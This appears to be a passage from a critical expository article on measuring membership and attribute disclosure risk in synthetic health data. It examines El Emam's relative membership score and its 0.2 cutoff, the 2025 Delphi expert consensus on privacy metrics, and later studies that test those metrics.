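The share of members among the targets matters because F1 depends on how many non-members the attack could wrongly identify as members. In one of the study's simulations, the training data had 5,000 of about 91,000 Ontario COVID-19 cases, so n/N was 0.055. Suppose an attack identifies 80 percent of members and 20 percent of non-members as members. If 500 of 1,000 targets are members, it makes 400 correct claims and 100 false ones, and its F1 is 0.80. If only 55 are members, it makes 44 correct claims and 189 false ones, and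 its F1 is 0.31. Mosquera and Fang (2022), in *Evaluating Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data Using Membership Disclosure*, make the same point with this dataset, where the usual share of one half overestimates the risk. That share would underestimate the risk if the training data covered more than half of the population.

El Emam and colleagues chose to improve this method instead of using a shadow model, in which the adversary trains imitation generators to learn how to recognize membership. They thought it unrealistic to assume that an adversary would have a large reference dataset and know the details of the generator.

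### Comparing the attack with a guess

An F1 of 0.31 means little until we know what an adversary could score without the synthetic data. The best blind strategy is to claim that everybody is a member. Recall is then 1 and precision is n/N, which gives an F1 known here as the guessing baseline:

F_max = 2(n/N) / (1 + n/N)

The relative membership score, M, is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the attack achieves:

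M = (F1 − F_max) / (1 − F_max)

If the training data covers a tenth of the population, the baseline is 0.2/1.1, or 0.18. An attack with an F1 of 0.30 then has an M of 0.12/0.82, or about 0.14. El Emam and colleagues accept scores up to 0.2, so this dataset would pass.

F1 scores are easy to misread without a baseline. The highest membership F1 score in Yan and colleagues' study was 0.276, which they called low because it was under a third. But about 70 percent of their targets were members, so an attacker who guessed that every target was a member would have scored 0.82.

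The 0.2 cutoff is a convention taken from earlier researchers, who had accepted a 20 percent improvement over a naive baseline. The 2022 study doesn't derive it from any estimate of harm. Applying the 20 percent figure to M also makes the limit fairly lenient when the baseline is low. At a baseline of 0.5, a 20 percent increase and an M of 0.2 both give an F1 of 0.6. At a baseline of 0.18, a 20 percent increase gives an F1 of 0.22, but an M of 0.2 allows 0.35. The 2025 consensus returned to this cutoff.

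El Emam and colleagues also suggest using M to tune the generator. The generator would keep its full utility score if M is at most 0.2 and lose part of it if M is higher.

### What the simulations found

To check the n/N rule, the team treated four large datasets as populations, so that they could run the adversary's attack directly. They fitted sequential trees and a GAN called CTGAN to samples of 5,000, 15,000 and 25,000 records, then attacked with 1,000 targets drawn from the whole population. They repeated each attack 50 times and compared the results with those from the partitioning method. When the share of members was n/N, the two methods' average F1 scores differed by at most 0.01 in all 24 comparisons. With other shares, the partitioning method's estimates were wrong, sometimes by a large margin.

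The results for 25,000 training records are below. The M values are the present author's calculation from the study's average F1 scores.

| Dataset | Guessing baseline | F1, trees | M, trees | F1, GAN | M, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario COVID-19 cases | 0.43 | 0.432 | 0.00 | 0.432 | 0.00 |
| Washington hospital discharges | 0.32 | 0.454 | 0.19 | 0.240 | −0.13 |
| Canadian Community Health Survey | 0.33 | 0.327 | 0.00 | 0.327 | 0.00 |
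| Nexoid COVID-19 survey | 0.67 | 0.564 | −0.31 | 0.502 | −0.49 |

All the scores are below 0.2, but the trees barely pass on the Washington data. Their score rises with the size of the training data, from about 0.08 for 5,000 records to 0.16 for 15,000 and 0.19 for 25,000, the largest sample tested.

The zeros are weak evidence of privacy. The Ontario data has six variables, and the attack classifies anyone who differs from a synthetic record on five or fewer as a member of the original dataset. Matching a synthetic record on one variable, such as sex, is therefore enough, so the attack classifies almost everyone as a member and scores the same as a blind guess. The health survey has 15 variables, but its F1 also equals the baseline, which suggests a similar problem. A stricter matching rule might or might not have found a leak in either dataset.

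### Seven cancer trials

El Emam and colleagues then applied the test to synthetic versions of seven cancer trials, all made with sequential trees. For each one, they defined the population as the participants in similar trials from the same period and overlapping places. The scores ranged from −1.42 to 0.052, and the team concluded that sequential synthesis could allow wider sharing of such data. (The −0.0137 printed for one colorectal cancer trial must be a slip, since the lowest possible score for a trial and population of those sizes is −0.0128.)

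El Emam and colleagues interpret a negative score to mean that an adversary using the synthetic data does worse than blind guessing. This is true when success is measured by F1, but an attack with a negative score can still be dangerous. The trial that scored −1.42 had 773 patients from a population of 1,310, so the baseline F1 was 0.74 and the attack's F1 was about 0.38. An attack that made mediocre claims could get that F1, but so could one that named 23 percent of the members and made no false claims, which would be a serious breach for those patients.

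This also complicates the advice on choosing a population. El Emam and colleagues recommend assuming a smaller population when its size is uncertain, on the grounds that this raises the estimated risk. A smaller population raises F1, but it also raises the baseline. For the attack that claims 80 percent of members and 20 percent of non-members, M is 0.40 if the training data covers half of the population. If it covers four fifths, F1 rises from 0.80 to 0.86 but M falls to −0.22, so a custodian who chose the smaller population to be careful would pass a dataset that should have failed.

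The team acknowledges that its results describe average performance, not the worst case. Replica Analytics, El Emam's company, collaborated on both the 2020 and 2022 studies and employed his co-authors.

### A stronger attack

*Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (Pathak, Basak and Jana, 2026) used the partitioning method as the baseline for a stronger test. Like the baseline, the new test measures each target's distance to the nearest synthetic record. It replaces the fixed cutoff with estimates of which distances are typical of members and of non-members, and uses these to give each target a probability of membership. The custodian makes the estimates using the true membership labels, which an outside adversary would not have.

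Half of the targets were members, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With CTGAN, the same type of GAN that El Emam's team had used, the attack was right about 84 percent of the time on Texas hospital records but only 50 percent on British census records. With a Bayesian network, it was right 97.5 percent of the time on the Texas records. Pathak and colleagues did not attack data from sequential trees, so these results don't contradict the cancer trial scores, but they show that a generator's privacy risk can vary widely between datasets.

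Pathak and colleagues also tried a version without the true labels. It got a higher F1 than the partitioning method when the distance cutoff was loose, but on the Boston hospital records its F1 only approached 0.67. When half the targets are members, an attacker can score 0.67 by calling every target a member, so by El Emam's measure this attack did roughly no better than the baseline.

Their main objection to the 2022 method is that an average such as F1 can hide a few people whom an attack identifies with near certainty. The cancer trial with a score of −1.42 shows that this is possible in principle. They also report that on synthetic census data, an attack with about 50 percent accuracy could still pick out at least a tenth of the members while misclassifying one non-member in a million. This example is less convincing because the test had only about 85,000 non-members, too few to measure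 such a rate, and Pathak and colleagues had found no significant difference between members' and non-members' distances in that dataset.

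## The 2025 expert consensus on which privacy measures to trust

El Emam's two tests are among many privacy measures. One survey, not limited to synthetic data, describes more than eighty, so a custodian who gets a bad score on one can look for a better one on another. In 2024, Pilgram and El Emam asked a panel of privacy researchers which measures to trust for synthetic data, and published the answers in the journal *Patterns* in July 2025. The panel supported measuring membership and attribute disclosure. It rejected the most common measure, similarity, and did not endorse the 0.2 cutoff from El Emam's 2022 study.

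### How the panel voted

Pilgram and El Emam used the Delphi method, in which experts score statements anonymously, see how the group scored them, and score them again. They began with a background report that reviewed existing measures and tested some in simulations. Experts from six privacy and health regulators commented on the report but did not vote. Pilgram and El Emam invited 20 researchers: 11 from the board of a data-privacy journal and the committee of a privacy conference, and nine recommended by those experts or the study's coordinators. Thirteen accepted and scored the statements in every round.

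The paper does not name the panelists, but they are almost certainly its co-authors, because it has exactly 13 authors besides Pilgram and El Emam and credits them only with reviewing and editing. One of them, Fida Dankar, works at El Emam's research institute. Another, Mark Elliot, helped devise one of the attribute measures that the background report criticizes. The panel was therefore less independent of the study and the measures than the phrase "invited experts" suggests.

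These are the votes in the third and last round. "Agree" includes "strongly agree", and "disagree" includes "strongly disagree".

| Statement, in short | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base measures on quasi-identifiers, which the custodian chooses | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Report scores for single synthetic datasets and across several | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Score all records, not a preselected "vulnerable" group | 0 | 2 | 11 |
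| Do not report similarity alone as privacy | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Measure membership only if targets come from the training data's population and the adversary would learn something new | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Report a membership F1 relative to guessing | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Use 0.2 as an anchor for the relative membership score | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Count attribute disclosure only for people in the data | 1 | 1 | 11 |
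| Compare attribute predictions with a baseline from people outside the data | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Treat a large gap from that baseline as unacceptable only if the prediction is also accurate | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Do not rely on epsilon unless it is close to 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |

A statement reached consensus if the middle half of its scores lay within one point of each other on a five-point scale. As many as three of the 13 panelists could therefore reject a statement outright without preventing consensus. Voting ended when no statement's scores had changed significantly since the previous round. Because the panel was small and the test was corrected for 11 statements, roughly nine panelists would have had to move in the same direction for a change to count as significant. The stability of the results is therefore not strong evidence that opinion had settled.

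### Why a close match may be harmless

Evaluators usually measure similarity by finding the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one, and they treat short distances as a privacy risk. Pilgram and El Emam give the example of a table of 1,000 people whose only two columns are gender and whether the person is an expert in privacy measures. If the four combinations are equally common, each describes about 250 people. Any decent generator will reproduce all four exactly, which gives the worst possible similarity score. Yet an adversary who finds a match has only about a 1 in 250 chance of picking the right person. If only two people shared those values, the similarity score would be the same, but the chance would be 1 in 2.

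A synthetic record may copy an unusual person's quasi-identifiers but have the wrong diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, the match is attribute disclosure. If the match reveals only that the person was in the training data, it is membership disclosure. The background report concludes that identity disclosure adds nothing to these two and does not fit synthetic data as a separate concept. Pilgram and El Emam are more cautious in the paper. They accept that a strict definition would count a correct link between a record and a person as identity disclosure even if the adversary learned nothing else from it, and they say that no existing measure captures this. Pilgram and her co-authors write in the published abstract that similarity measures "lack precise interpretation and should be avoided".

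### Why matching on everything can hide a leak

Many evaluators assume that the adversary knows every variable about a target, because they consider this the worst case. Pilgram and El Emam tested this assumption on ten health datasets. They used 50,000 records with 20 variables from each dataset as a population. They trained a generator on 10,000 of these records and simulated an attack on another random sample of 10,000. The adversary concluded that a target was in the training data if any synthetic record matched it on a chosen set of variables. Pilgram and El Emam tried all 1,048,575 possible sets on each dataset.

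On average, F1 fell as the adversary used more variables, and even the highest F1 dropped sharply when the adversary used all 20. Extra variables would have helped the adversary if the custodian had released the real records, since a member's own record always matches. A synthetic record seldom reproduces all 20 values, so an adversary who requires a match on all of them misses most members. A custodian who tests only complete matches may therefore release data that is vulnerable to an attack using fewer variables. Pilgram and El Emam advise custodians to decide which variables an adversary could know, try every combination of them, and report the highest score.

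That highest score has to be compared with guessing, because matching on sex alone already gives the baseline score, 0.33 in this simulation. In the Washington hospital data, some small sets of variables scored above the baseline, so the effect isn't only an artefact.

The advice is a correction to El Emam's 2022 membership test, which compared complete records and allowed a fixed number of differences. It is also a return to his 2020 model, in which he tried every combination of quasi-identifiers.

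Two panelists rejected the reliance on quasi-identifiers. They argued that custodians will disagree about what an adversary could know, and that somebody might know any given variable. For example, photographs can reveal that a person is obese, whereas a patient with interstitial nephropathy may not recognise the term, so "diagnosis" is a quasi-identifier for some conditions but not others. Pilgram and El Emam reply that assuming the adversary knows everything is also a judgement, and that the custodian would still have to search all the combinations, which may take too much computing. This is a fair reply, but the panel's support also depended on a concession. Seven panelists agreed with the first-round statement, which recommended quasi-identifiers "rather than" complete records, and ten agreed with the final wording, which allowed every variable to be a quasi-identifier.

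### The HIV story and the membership test

In a common example, an adversary learns that Bob has HIV by finding out that his record was in the training data, which only includes people with HIV. Pilgram points out in her slides that the usual test simulates a different attack, because it draws members and non-members from the same population. Everyone in the test therefore has HIV, and an adversary who chooses targets from this group already knows their diagnosis.

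Pilgram and El Emam compared the two situations in a simulation based on Ottawa, with 322,835 residents aged 20 to 39, of whom 2,172 had HIV. They trained a generator on 1,000 of the people with HIV, and the adversary matched targets on age and gender. The adversary's membership claims were right 46 percent of the time when the targets came from the people with HIV, and 0.3 percent of the time when they came from all young residents.

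These are the shares of members in the two groups, since 1,000 is 46 percent of 2,172 and 0.3 percent of 322,835. Pilgram and El Emam acknowledge that the adversary did no better than guessing. The simulation therefore shows that the choice of population greatly changes the score, but not that Bob is safe, because an adversary who knew his postcode and the dates of his hospital visits might do far better than 0.3 percent.

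The existing test suits a case such as a vaccine trial that recruits from the general public, where an opponent of vaccination wants to find out who took part. Twelve panelists agreed to limit the test to such cases, which leaves custodians without a standard test for the HIV case, where disclosure would probably hurt people more. El Emam's 2022 study compares fairly well because, of the 21 membership measures in the background report, only his explicitly specified which population the targets came from.

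### Membership scores and the 0.2 cutoff

The background report also improves the score itself. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is why a faultless attack on a few members can look harmless. A more general version has an adjustable weight, β:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 0.5 gives precision more weight. Suppose a tenth of the population is in the training data, and an attack identifies a tenth of the members with no false positives. Its F1 is 0.18, the same as the guessing baseline, so its relative membership score is 0. With β at 0.5, the attack scores 0.36 against a baseline of 0.12, which gives a relative score of 0.27, and the dataset correctly fails the 0.2 cutoff.

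This does not always work. For the cancer trial that scored −1.42 in 2022, a faultless attack on 23 percent of the members would still score about −0.12, because more than half of the population was in the trial, which made membership easy to guess.

The panel was unsure about the cutoff even after Pilgram and El Emam softened it. In the first round, they proposed that a score of up to 0.2 was "acceptably low", and five panelists agreed. In the last round, they only suggested 0.2 as an "anchor", a starting point that custodians could adjust, and four agreed. Some panelists objected to any fixed number because the right limit depends on how sensitive the data is and on whether the custodian reports an average or a maximum. Others saw too little evidence for 0.2, and they were right. Pilgram and El Emam again defended it by precedent, and two of the three studies they cited came from El Emam's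 own group.

### Separating a leak from general knowledge

Useful synthetic data lets an adversary predict sensitive facts even about people who weren't in the training data. If a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer may charge every smoker more, whether or not they took part. Pilgram and El Emam call this knowledge generation. They count as a leak only the additional accuracy of predictions about people in the training data, compared with predictions about people in holdout records.

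All 13 panelists accepted this baseline, but the gap alone is not enough to judge a dataset. Pilgram and El Emam compare a case where the AUROC is 0.4 for members and 0.1 for non-members with one where it is 0.9 and 0.6. The gap is 0.3 in both, but they regard only the second as a disclosure, because 0.4 is worse than chance. The example is a little unfortunate, since an adversary could reverse predictions with an AUROC of 0.1 to get an AUROC of 0.9. It is still sensible to give a gap more weight when the adversary's predictions about members are good.

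To turn this into a rule, the background report used labels from research on medical prediction models. Common labelling systems call an AUROC of 0.6 or less a failure, so the report proposed 0.6 as the limit for members. The labels change, from "poor" to "moderate" for example, about every 0.1 to 0.2 points, so it proposed 0.15 as the limit for the gap. A dataset would fail only if it exceeded both limits. But these labels describe how well a model predicts and have no connection to how much disclosure a patient should tolerate. In the second round, seven panelists supported the 0.6 limit and only two supported 0.15. Pilgram and El Emam dropped both values before the last vote, in which twelve panelists endorsed the two-threshold rule without specific values.

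The background report also criticizes El Emam's own 2020 model, which he had presented as a measure of "meaningful identity disclosure". The report reclassifies it as an "undifferentiated absolute" measure of attribute disclosure, meaning that it has no baseline for separating a leak from general knowledge. The report also rejects the model's rule that an adversary learns something only if the value is unusual. A bank manager who approved a risky loan because he believed the customer earned an exceptionally high salary would learn something important if the data revealed that the salary was ordinary. The missing baseline could make the 2020 scores too high, and the rule about unusual values could make them too low, so the scores alone don't show how much the synthetic data leaked.

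One panelist disagreed with counting only people in the data. Pilgram and El Emam cite a legal analysis that supports this objection, because it finds that an inference about someone outside the data might still be personal information in California. They leave harms from such inferences to a broader ethical review, so a dataset can pass their test and still help an insurer single out smokers.

### What epsilon can and cannot guarantee

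Differential privacy limits leaks in advance, through the design of the generator. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one person's record, M is the generator and S is any set of possible outputs, it requires

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's record can therefore raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With an epsilon of 0.1 the factor is 1.1, so the record has little effect on the result. With an epsilon of 1 the factor is 2.7, and with 10 it is about 22,000. The US Census Bureau used 17.14 for its 2020 file on persons, which gives a factor of nearly 28 million. With an epsilon of 0 the output cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but tells users nothing about the data.

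Researchers have used or accepted epsilon values from 0.1 to almost 10 as small or reasonable. Eleven panelists agreed that epsilon is not an adequate privacy measure unless it is close to 0, and that custodians should otherwise run the same tests they would run on any synthetic data. The two neutral panelists would have accepted "small" instead of "close to 0". The panel had split over an earlier and much stronger statement, that custodians should prefer generators without differential privacy, and it was dropped after the first round.

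Pilgram and El Emam ask whether any epsilon other than 0 has a clear interpretation in terms of privacy. This goes too far, because the inequality holds at every epsilon, however much an adversary knows. But a large epsilon does not rule out a serious leak. Simulated attacks can find such a leak but cannot rule one out either. Testing is worthwhile even when epsilon is small, because programmers make mistakes. The background report cites an audit of six popular implementations that found errors, including one that leaked metadata directly from the original data.

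### People whom an average hides

Like Pathak and colleagues, other researchers who design attacks object that an average can hide a few badly exposed people. The background report discusses 2022 work by Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, who chose five records with rare values and compared synthetic data generated with and without each one.

The panel recommended scoring every record, since nobody can know in advance which ones are most exposed. A rare diagnosis can even protect a patient, because if nine of the ten synthetic records that resemble hers list diabetes, an adversary will guess diabetes and be wrong. Testing only five unusual people could therefore miss the person at greatest risk.

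This is a good argument against choosing targets by rarity, but it doesn't address the objection to averages. A custodian can score every record and still report a single F1 or AUROC for the whole group. Suppose the synthetic data reveals the diagnosis of one member in a hundred with certainty and gives no information about anybody else. The AUROC is then about 0.51 for members and 0.5 for non-members. Under the proposed limit of 0.15 on the gap, a generator could reveal the diagnoses of about 16 percent of its training patients with certainty and still pass.

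Pilgram and El Emam recommend reporting the maximum over combinations of variables, not over people. The background report mentions the highest score for any record and the share of records above a limit as possible summaries, but none of the 11 statements requires either. The report also does not recommend tests that are too slow to run on every record, which excludes the method of Stadler and her co-authors because it needs new synthetic data for each person. Custodians could answer much of the objection by publishing the scores of the records most at risk alongside the average.

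A similar problem affects El Emam's advice to release ten synthetic datasets. The panel wants custodians to report privacy scores for individual datasets as well as an average across several. But each score assumes an adversary who has only one dataset, so the average doesn't measure the risk from a real adversary, who would have all ten.

### Testing the tests

The panel judged the measures mainly by argument, with a few simulations. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the measures would detect known risks, which they planted in synthetic data by inserting real records directly, letting generators overfit, and varying epsilon. Most of the measures rose consistently with the planted risk. The measured risk was usually proportional to the share of real records inserted, although a high proportion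 of categorical variables could amplify it.

To be useful, a measure must at least detect copied patients, and it is reassuring that most did. This does not settle the argument about similarity. A similarity measure should respond to copied records, since it detects copying, but the panel objected that it responds just as strongly to harmless copies, like the four combinations in the two-column table. Testing that would require planting copies of ordinary people and of unusual people separately and comparing the scores.

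Boudewijn, Coyle and colleagues (2025) reached two conclusions similar to the panel's in *Toward Practical Anonymity*, a white paper from an industry group at the IEEE Standards Association. They find simulated attacks easier to interpret than other measures because each one represents a concrete threat. They also write that no measure has a universal threshold, so a custodian has to make the case for each dataset and judge the remaining risk. Mark Elliot is an author of both documents, so their agreement is not fully independent.

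The white paper differs from the consensus in the attacks it covers. Besides membership and attribute inference, Boudewijn and colleagues include singling out, which means isolating one person's records, and linkability, which means connecting two records about the same person or group. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues explain that in 2014 European data protection authorities named singling out, linkability and inference as risks that anonymization must prevent. The background report treats singling out as part of membership and attribute disclosure, and none of the panel's 11 statements covers linkability. A European custodian who followed all of the panel's advice could therefore still face a legal question. The white paper is not an IEEE standard, but it recommends that the association start work on one.
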